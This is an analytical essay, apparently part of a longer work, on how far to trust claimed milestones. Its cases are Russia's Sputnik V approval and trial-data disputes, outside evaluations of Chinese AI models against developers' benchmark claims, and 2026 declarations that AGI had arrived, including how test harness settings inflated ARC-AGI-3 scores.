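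On 11 August Russia had results only from the first two trial phases, and had published none of them. Caddy pointed out in *Russian SARS-CoV-2 vaccine*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, that nobody yet knew which immune response protected people from Covid, so even excellent antibody results could not show that the vaccine worked. Six other vaccines were already in phase 3.

Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues (2020) published the details in The Lancet on 4 September, in *Safety and immunogenicity of an rAd26 and rAd5 vector-based... vaccine*. The vaccine consists of two injections three weeks apart. Each contains a modified adenovirus (a family that includes some common cold viruses) carrying the gene for the coronavirus's spike protein, so that the body learns to recognise the spike. The second injection uses a different adenovirus, in case the body has become immune to the first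 virus.

The researchers had tested the vaccine on 76 adults, mostly in their twenties and thirties. Thirty-six received only one of its two components. The other 40 received both, but half of them had a freeze-dried version that the health ministry did not register until 26 August. Therefore, only 20 people had received the full course of the product Putin announced.

The results were good but limited. No volunteer had a serious reaction, though half had a fever. All of them produced antibodies, and those who had both doses had about as many virus-blocking antibodies as patients who had recovered from Covid. But the researchers had no placebo group, did not assign volunteers at random, and followed them for at most 42 days. They wrote that the vaccine's effectiveness needed further investigation. The ministry's press release had nevertheless suggested that immunity would last two years.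 Science's *Russia's Approval of a COVID-19 Vaccine Is Less Than Meets the Press Release* (2020) reported that this figure apparently came from Gamaleya's earlier vaccines.

### First by its own rules

Russia could register the vaccine because a decree of 3 April 2020 allowed the ministry to approve a medicine provisionally in an emergency, on condition that a large trial followed. On 29 July the deputy prime minister, Tatyana Golikova, said that "conditional" certification was planned for August, according to TASS's *COVID-19 vaccines by Gamaleya Center, Vektor are most promising* (2020). In the remarks Interfax reported two weeks later, Putin said simply that Russia had registered a vaccine.

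The official documents were much more cautious than his statements. Science reported that the certificate allowed doctors to vaccinate "a small number of citizens from vulnerable groups", including medical staff and the elderly, but ruled out wide use until 1 January 2021. A later edition of the health ministry's instructions for the vaccine opens with a warning that the ministry had registered it under the emergency procedure and on limited clinical data. The regulator did not approve the phase 3 trial until 26 August, fifteen days after the registration.

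The claim that the vaccine was the "first registered" was true under Russian law. China had cleared a similar vaccine for its armed forces in June, but had not registered it for the public. The claim that it had "passed all necessary tests" was true in the same narrow sense, because the decree had reduced the number of tests required. Most people who heard the announcement probably thought the vaccine had passed the kind of trial that vaccines usually go through, but that trial had not started. A government that sets the criteria for a milestone can meet it by changing them, and could do the same with AGI.

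A government can honestly grant a vaccine provisional approval in a pandemic. Svetlana Zavidova, who heads an association of clinical research organisations in Russia, told Science that the Russian procedure resembled American emergency authorisation, although the American regulator has an independent committee to advise it. But she had asked the ministry the day before the announcement to wait for phase 3 results, and she said, "I feel only shame for our country." Britain and the United States waited for phase 3 results before authorising their first Covid vaccines that December.

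The label brought Russia attention and apparently attracted customers. Within days there were reports of preorders for a billion doses, according to *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19*, a later review.

### The repeated values

Days after the Lancet paper appeared, Enrico Bucci, a biologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, and other scientists published an open letter about odd patterns in its graphs. Volunteers who had received different versions of the vaccine seemed to have identical antibody levels. Bucci, Andreev and colleagues (2020) raised this with The Lancet in *Safety and efficacy of the Russian COVID-19 vaccine* and asked for each volunteer's data.

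Logunov and colleagues replied in the same issue that the coincidences came from the way they measured antibodies. A laboratory keeps halving the concentration of a blood sample until the test no longer reacts, so a result can be 800, 1,600 or 3,200 but nothing in between. With nine people in a group and about five possible values, some groups will look alike. The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies Claims of 'Highly Improbable' Coronavirus Vaccine Results* quoted one of the paper's peer reviewers, who had reviewed the complaints and was still satisfied with the data.

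The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require the individual figures, which the authors promised to share on request. Bucci and others said the following May that they had asked several times and never received an answer.

### From 20 cases to 78

The phase 3 trial began in Moscow on 7 September, with three people receiving the vaccine for every one who received the placebo. On 9 November Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine was 90 percent effective, based on 94 cases of Covid. Two days later Gamaleya announced that its vaccine was 92 percent effective, based on 20 cases. *Sputnik V and Russia's covid-19 vaccine race* (Vlassov, 2021) noted that the trial's public registration had not mentioned any early analysis.

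The trial had three vaccinated people for each person on the placebo, so 92 percent effectiveness across 20 cases implies about 4 cases among the vaccinated and 16 in the placebo group. Numbers that small are compatible with a true effectiveness of anywhere from about 74 to 98 percent, but they would be very unlikely if the vaccine were useless. The main question was therefore whether the count could be trusted.

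Many scientists doubted Gamaleya's result, and its announcement two days after Pfizer's made them more suspicious. But Pfizer's result was also a reason to take Gamaleya's more seriously. Both vaccines teach the immune system to recognise the spike protein, and Pfizer's trial, which Russia did not control, had just shown that this could work.

*Safety and efficacy of an rAd26 and rAd5 vector-based... vaccine* (Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues, 2021) reported the full interim results in The Lancet on 2 February 2021. Of the 21,977 people in the trial, 19,866 had received both doses and counted towards the main result. From the day of the second dose, 16 of the 14,964 vaccinated people caught Covid, compared with 62 of the 4,902 people given the placebo.

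1. Risk with the vaccine: 16 ÷ 14,964 = 0.107 percent.
2. Risk with the placebo: 62 ÷ 4,902 = 1.265 percent.
3. Share of the risk that remains: 0.107 ÷ 1.265 = 0.085, so the vaccine removed about 91.5 percent of it.

The published figure was 91.6 percent, with a margin of error from 85.6 to 95.2 percent. It comes from the same calculation, using odds instead of risks.

### Doubts about the large trial

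In May 2021 Bucci and a different group of co-authors, including Vlassov, published *Data discrepancies and substandard reporting of interim data of Sputnik V phase 3 trial* (Bucci, Berkhof and colleagues, 2021). They complained that the investigators would release data only after the trial ended, and then only with the approval of, among others, a "security department". Ten days after the trial began, the investigators had changed the main measure of success to count cases from the second dose instead of the first, and they had not publicly explained why. Some numbers did not add up. In one table the age groups came to 338 people, but the stated total was 342.

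The strangest result was how evenly the vaccine seemed to protect people of different ages:

| Age group | Reported effectiveness |
|---|---|
| 18–30 | 91.9% |
| 31–40 | 90.0% |
| 41–50 | 91.3% |
| 51–60 | 92.7% |
| Over 60 | 91.8% |

Only 16 vaccinated people had caught Covid, or about three per age group. One case more or less would typically move a group's efficacy figure by nearly three points, so the five results should have varied more by chance, even if the vaccine worked equally well at every age. Bucci and colleagues calculated that results this even would occur about four times in a thousand. Kyle Sheldrick of the University of New South Wales and his colleagues simulated the trial many times and got such even results in fewer than one in a thousand runs, Chemistry World reported. When they ran the same simulation for other Covid vaccines, those results looked normal, according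 to Health Policy Watch.

This is a real reason for suspicion, though a little weaker than it sounds, because Bucci and colleagues ran 18 similar tests on other parts of the paper and found nothing else seriously wrong. If all 19 tests were independent, a four-in-a-thousand coincidence would turn up in at least one of them about 7 percent of the time.

The trial may also have been less blind than reported. OSW's *Sputnik V* (2021), an analysis by a Warsaw think tank, mentions social media reports that some volunteers had their antibodies tested, which would have told them whether they had received the vaccine. Volunteers who knew they were vaccinated might have taken more risks, making the vaccine look less effective than it was, or been less likely to get tested for Covid, making it look more effective.

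The Russian researchers said the inconsistencies were typing errors that they had corrected, according to ThePrint. They also said that The Lancet had received the full protocol and that registration in 51 countries confirmed their transparency. That last argument is poor because the 51 regulators may have relied on the same report from Gamaleya, in which case their approvals were no more independent than the endorsements of the Hanxin chip in Shanghai. The Moscow Times' *Leaked Sputnik V Report Shows More Inconsistencies in Clinical Trial Data* quoted André Gillibert, a French biostatistician and one of Bucci's co-authors, who thought some of the errors in a leaked copy of that report were probably accidental and others too severe to explain away.

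None of this comes close to showing that the vaccine did not work. Three-quarters of the volunteers were vaccinated, so if the vaccine had been useless, about 59 of the 78 cases should have been among them, but the trial found 16. Sloppy tables can't produce a gap that large, though fabrication could, and outsiders could not rule that out without the data.

### Regulators and other countries' records

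Neither the World Health Organization nor the European Union cleared Sputnik V during the pandemic. In January 2023, *Gamaleya COVID-19 vaccine*, a page kept by PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas, still listed the decision on emergency use as pending until WHO had all the data. The European Medicines Agency had started a rolling review, assessing data as they arrived, but the EU did not authorise the vaccine. WHO inspectors had also criticised a Russian plant that filled the vials.

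These applications stalled over missing data and manufacturing standards, and neither body concluded that the vaccine was ineffective. The concern about manufacturing was reasonable, because a good trial of one batch is weak evidence about a later batch that was badly made. Slovakia complained that its doses did not match those supplied elsewhere, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Russian's Sputnik V Controversy On Raw Data*, but approved the vaccine anyway.

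The best independent evidence came from countries that used Sputnik V and kept their own records. In Argentina, researchers found that a single dose cut infections by more than three-quarters among people aged 60 to 79. In Hungary, which was using five vaccines in early 2021, researchers estimated from national records that two doses of Sputnik V prevented more than 80 percent of infections and more than 90 percent of Covid deaths, about as many as Pfizer's vaccine did.

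Neither country assigned vaccines at random, so the people who got Sputnik V may have been healthier than others. Hungary's government had chosen to buy the vaccine and had some interest in its success. But the Chinese Sinopharm vaccine, which it had also bought, looked noticeably weaker in the same Hungarian data. The protection was against the variants of early 2021, and every vaccine of that generation protected less well against later ones. Sputnik V probably worked about as well as Gamaleya said, or not much worse.

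### What was reasonable to believe in August 2020

Putin could not have known that the vaccine was effective when he said it was. Malenkov was in a similar position in 1953, when he claimed a hydrogen bomb four days before the test. Many people abroad treated Putin's unproven claim as false, but there were reasons to think the vaccine might work. Gamaleya was an experienced laboratory that already had a licensed Ebola vaccine, and its Covid vaccine resembled the one from Oxford and AstraZeneca, which was already in phase 3. Caddy thought the early release reckless but still wrote that the Russian vaccine could prove valuable. Argentina's 1951 claim of fusion power had no comparable support.

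A reasonable forecaster might have given the vaccine at least an even chance of passing its main trial. Putin's announcement should hardly have changed that estimate, because he had the same reasons to make it whether or not the vaccine would pass. Anyone who believed him would have been mostly right, but the evidence for that came from a trial that had not yet enrolled its first volunteer when he spoke.

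## China's AI models and what outside testers found

Several Chinese AI companies have released their models, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. This makes the companies' claims much easier to check than claims about bombs or missiles. Russia, by contrast, never gave critics the individual records from its vaccine trial. But these Chinese companies are private, and the Chinese claim that came closest to AGI was made by a state-supported research institute.

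### Tong Tong, a virtual child

In January 2024 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) presented Tong Tong, an animated little girl in a simulated home, at an exhibition. BIGAI, which the Beijing city government and the science ministry helped set up in 2020, called Tong Tong the world's first general intelligent agent and compared its abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old. The institute's director, Zhu Songchun, said that Tong Tong had a mind and could tell right from wrong.

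In the demonstrations, the character straightened a crooked picture, fetched a stool when the picture hung too high, and wiped up spilled milk, all without instructions. The institute argued that Tong Tong differed from a chatbot because it chose its own tasks according to built-in needs and values instead of waiting for a request. This is a reasonable research aim, but the institute also built the simulated rooms. A program in a simulation can get the exact position of every object from the software, while a robot in a real kitchen has to work out positions from its cameras.

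As with Russia's vaccine decree, BIGAI had defined the milestone that it then said it was reaching. The "Tong Test", which its researchers published the year before, sets out five levels of general intelligence and measures them in a virtual world. A program with some of a toddler's abilities can be "general" in BIGAI's sense and still be nowhere near AGI as most people use the term.

In 2025 the institute presented a second version, which it compared to a child of five or six. By then foreign governments and investors were paying far more attention to a company that had not claimed AGI.

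### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 with a detailed technical report that gave the model's training cost.

1. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for the Chinese market.
2. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 0.119 million chip-hours, and the final tuning took 0.005 million, for a total of 2.788 million.
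3. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

The report stated that the total covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. The total also left out salaries and data. The $2 was an assumed price, so the total does not show what DeepSeek spent on buying its chips.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems step by step before answering. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, hardly anyone had heard of the company before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. Many commentators took $5.6 million as the price of R1, or even of everything DeepSeek had done, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. Those data centres also serve customers and train many models, including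 ones that fail, so the fair comparison is with the final training run of another model. Dario Amodei, head of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, wrote that month that one of his company's best models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On that comparison DeepSeek was cheaper, but not a thousand times cheaper. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated, from outside the company, that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total.

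In September 2025, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in Nature, which gave the cost of turning V3 into R1 as $294,000. Some people misread this figure as the full cost of R1, but it comes on top of the cost of V3. The company also disclosed that it owned some older and more restricted Nvidia chips, which it had used for preparatory experiments.

Because DeepSeek's models have open weights, outsiders can test their ability without trusting the company. Outsiders can check whether the stated cost is possible, but they can't confirm what the work cost, because the weights would be the same whether the developer succeeded on the first attempt or the fiftieth. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

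1. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the run needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
2. The main run's 2.664 million chip-hours are about 9.6 billion chip-seconds.
3. Each chip therefore had to do about 340 trillion operations a second, which is about a sixth of its top speed at the low precision that DeepSeek mostly used.

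That speed is ordinary, so the chip-hour figure is believable. But the token count comes from DeepSeek itself, and the calculation doesn't cover failed runs.

### The American government as examiner

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first results in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model won on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

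The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department calls the Chinese systems "adversary AI" in its instructions. The testers therefore work for a government that wants the Chinese models to do badly, so the details of their tests matter more than usual.

In December 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, to be the best Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. Kimi scored 93 percent on a set of high-school mathematics problems, against 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40 percent against GPT-5's 73.5 percent.

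The clearest comparison between a developer's claim and an outside test comes from CAISI (2026), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Some of the results are below.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 74% | 79% | 81% |
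| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model about two months old, on the well-known public benchmarks. DeepSeek was well behind on hacking and on the two benchmarks whose questions developers could not have seen.

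CAISI combined the scores with a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two. Each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400) ≈ 14. So on a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 about 76 percent.

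CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months.

CAISI ran the model on its own machines and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between their overall results came mostly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to publish, while CAISI says it fixed its list before seeing any results. Chinese models may also have been trained on more of the public questions, or similar ones. The security firm Irregular later found that GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), repeatedly reproduced code from memory when told not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

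CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap also depends on its choice to give equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Giving more weight to mathematics and less to hacking would have produced a smaller gap.

### Zhipu and Moonshot in the summer of 2026

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and said its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Three weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. CAISI tried to test the model fairly, using Zhipu's recommended prompt for the mathematics problems, which raised its scores by 5 to 10 percent. It also agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out.

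Moonshot made a more careful claim for Kimi K3, released on 16 July. According to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026), the company said that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat their second-tier ones on benchmarks including coding. Outside rankings mostly fit that claim. K3 came third on the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. UDN's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6* reported that a comparison by a Nikkei publication and the American firm Weights & Biases put K3 sixth, ahead of Google's models.

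K3 did much worse at hacking. A week after its release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reported the results of a joint test by the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks, K3 scored 32 percent. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

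Moonshot's claim was about overall ability, so a poor hacking score does not refute it. A buyer who wants a model to write software might reasonably believe Moonshot, while a defence ministry would care more about the hacking result.

In August Zhipu said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 on a hacking benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). This was the boldest of these claims, and it was partly right. Anthropic, which had an incentive to play the result down, reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent. But CAISI's parent agency estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.

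### How far behind, and who says so

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested in its report on V4 Pro that CAISI probably has a political agenda, noting that CAISI showed American models pulling away while Artificial Analysis showed a roughly steady gap. The suspicion is fair, but other testers' results mostly support CAISI's. UK AISI, the British institute, separately tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability and matched it on short tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the same American model CAISI had chosen as its match. Britain is an American ally, so its test is less independent than a Swiss or Indian one would be, but UK AISI used its own tasks. CAISI has also published results that Lutnick would not have chosen. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model was cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American equivalent on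 five of seven benchmarks.

Even so, estimates of the gap vary a good deal. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the American think tank CNAS that the Chinese website Huxiu published in translation, put it at three to twelve months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* collected several estimates from the autumn. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that made the gap look tiny.

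| Who estimated | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI's parent agency, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3, hacking only | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models, September 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
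| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | Best model from each country, November 2026 | 47 points against 65 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | Best model from each country on LiveBench, October 2026 | 3 percent of the score |

The last two rows are weeks apart, yet the Chinese score is 28 percent lower in one and 3 percent lower in the other. Anthropic released a stronger model in between, and Artificial Analysis had recently added harder benchmarks. A difference in scores also can't be converted into a length of time. When the leading models have similar scores on a test, a small difference may represent months of work. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

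Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ partly because they are made at different times. The measured gap is smallest when a Chinese company releases a new model and then grows until the next release. All these comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so they probably understate the American lead.

Four days after Bloomberg Intelligence published its figure, the state-run China Daily put the gap at "around 3 percent, the lowest on record" in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The newspaper chose the most flattering number available, but the number was real, and the newspaper claimed only that China had nearly caught up. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans do much of the exaggerating. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models trailing, yet people in Washington keep saying that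 China is about to win, partly because they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

### Perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad

Huawei, which makes phones and chips, and Xiaohongshu, a social media company, announced in July 2026 that their AI systems had scored 100 percent on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AFP reported. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

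The Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and markers grade the contestants' written proofs. In 2025 the contest's own markers gave Google DeepMind's system 35 points out of 42. OpenAI claimed the same score, but three former medallists it had recruited marked its proofs. A perfect score would be verified if the contest's markers awarded it. A score from a company's own panel would be weaker evidence, though any mathematician can check the proofs once the company publishes them.

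A published proof cannot show how many attempts the system made or whether anyone helped it. Still, the announcements are easy to believe, because the best systems had solved five of the six problems a year earlier. They are also weak evidence of AGI, since mathematics is the field where Chinese models have come closest to American ones.

### Charges of copying

American officials say that Chinese companies got much of this ability by distillation, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of questions and training their own models to give similar answers. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees' Republican chairmen wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs,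 and that much of China's apparent progress depended on this.

Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their gains, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek gave the fullest answer when it published its R1 paper. It told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that V3's training data, gathered from the web, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said this was incidental. That is plausible, since such text is common online, but outsiders cannot check because DeepSeek has not released the data. The House chairmen relied partly on classified briefings, so the public cannot fully check their claims either.

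The charge is probably true to some extent, but it is unclear how much of the progress distillation accounts for. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why K3 does so much better on general benchmarks than at hacking. But a company that simply put less effort into its model's hacking ability would get the same pattern. A better test may be under way, because American companies have been tightening their defences. If copying mattered a lot, Chinese models should now fall further behind. However, the American government has also cut Chinese companies' access to rented chips, so a wider gap would fit either explanation.

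A distilled model has its own weights and really can do what it does in tests, whereas the Hanxin chip was a Motorola product with the name sanded off. But copying would undermine a claim to be ahead, because a developer that depends on a rival's answers will find it hard to go much further than the rival has.

### Exaggeration by months

DeepSeek and Zhipu claimed more than outside tests supported, typically by a few months of progress. Moonshot's claim for K3 roughly matched what others measured. DeepSeek's cost figure was accurate as worded, and the exaggeration came mostly from foreign commentators. None of these companies was caught claiming an ability its model lacked altogether, as Richter was when he claimed to have achieved fusion. Only BIGAI's claim was far out of proportion to the evidence, and BIGAI had released nothing comparable for outsiders to test.

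This record is fairly good evidence about companies that expect outsiders to download their models within days, but much weaker evidence about what a government would say of a system it kept to itself. CAISI needed three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, while Hanxin went unexposed for almost three years. The House chairmen wrote that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it restricts access, the next Chinese claim will be harder to check than those made in 2026.

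## Declarations of AGI in 2026 and forecasts of an official one

No national government appears to have formally declared AGI by early December 2026. The heads of two American companies that stood to profit from the idea came closest to declaring it that year. President Donald Trump used a grander term than AGI, but he used it to rename existing technology.

### What Huang and Brockman said

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that OpenAI and many other developers use to train their models. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how far away the world was from an AI that could start, grow and run a company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

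He then mentioned OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running AI agents, and imagined an agent creating a digital influencer or a social app that became an instant success. According to NDTV's *'I Think We've Achieved AGI'*, he added that people use a lot of these things for a couple of months before they die away, and that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia, the company he runs, were "zero per cent". So by Huang's standard, a business that was briefly worth a billion dollars was enough for AGI.

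TechSpot reported that Huang, on a call with investors in late August, called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

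He had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He explained that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognise, but that this had not happened.

Brockman qualified his remarks and never quite said that Astra was AGI, and OpenAI wrote only that the model represented "a generational leap in capability". On Sunday 6 September, Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI, and announced that 400,000 more of Nvidia's processors were coming online next. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* prints the whole post. Huang had dropped Brockman's qualifications within three days, much as the headlines of 1958 left out Sir John Cockcroft's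 remaining doubt about fusion.

The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. In March Huang had accepted Fridman's definition, based on a billion-dollar company, and Fox Business notes that he and Nvidia have also defined AGI as a system that gets top marks in professional examinations. In September he mentioned neither definition.

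### Two scores on one test

Brockman particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this ability, at about 40 minutes a task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. The improvement is useful but doesn't obviously justify announcing a new era.

Another result, a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, got more attention. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designed this benchmark to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. The player gets a simple turn-based game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games and took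 the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

ARC Prize tested Astra on games it does not publish, with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember from one move to the next. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it passes on only the notes that the model chooses to write for itself. The second harness uses OpenAI's own settings. It keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and when the record of the game gets too long, it condenses it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives all twelve results:

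| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with OpenAI's settings and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness at maximum effort, so the harness accounts for most of the difference between the two famous scores.

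OpenAI had complained about the standard harness five weeks before the launch. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game from scratch. Turning on the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

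This complaint is fair, since OpenAI's products normally run with those settings on and any customer can use them. ARC Prize's answer is also fair, because it wants to compare companies under identical conditions and thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. For a buyer, the higher score is the better guide to what Astra can do, but the lower one is better for comparing it with other models.

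Many reports did neither and compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out after the site made the same mistake in its launch coverage. That is still a very large jump from one model to the next.

Even Astra's lower score, 62.7 percent, is above the 48 percent that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester. The comparison is loose, because the human estimate is for the public games and Astra's score came from different ones. With OpenAI's settings at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

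### Why the test does not settle it

ARC Prize had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning about Astra, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most human work lacks. The result shows that Astra can learn a small, closed world about as efficiently as a person. That would have astonished most researchers two years earlier, but learning such worlds is only a small part of "most cognitive tasks."

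The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when Nvidia built a software harness for it. If the benchmark proves that Astra is AGI, it also proves that Opus 5 is AGI when it runs in Nvidia's harness.

Astra did less well on broader tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also did worse than Sol on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so under that definition the workplace result matters more than the puzzle games. If Astra was AGI, it is hard to see why Fable 5.1 was not.

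Reporters at Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that the company had also changed five of its own results after publication. Astra's reported rate of invented facts went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected the company of rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improved. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought last-minute changes were normal before a launch.

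One of the suspicious changes, to the ARC-AGI-3 score, probably has an ordinary explanation. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave the score as 98.6 percent, and the published page gave 99.9. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's table, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of six runs, and since all six scored above 96 percent, the choice hardly mattered.

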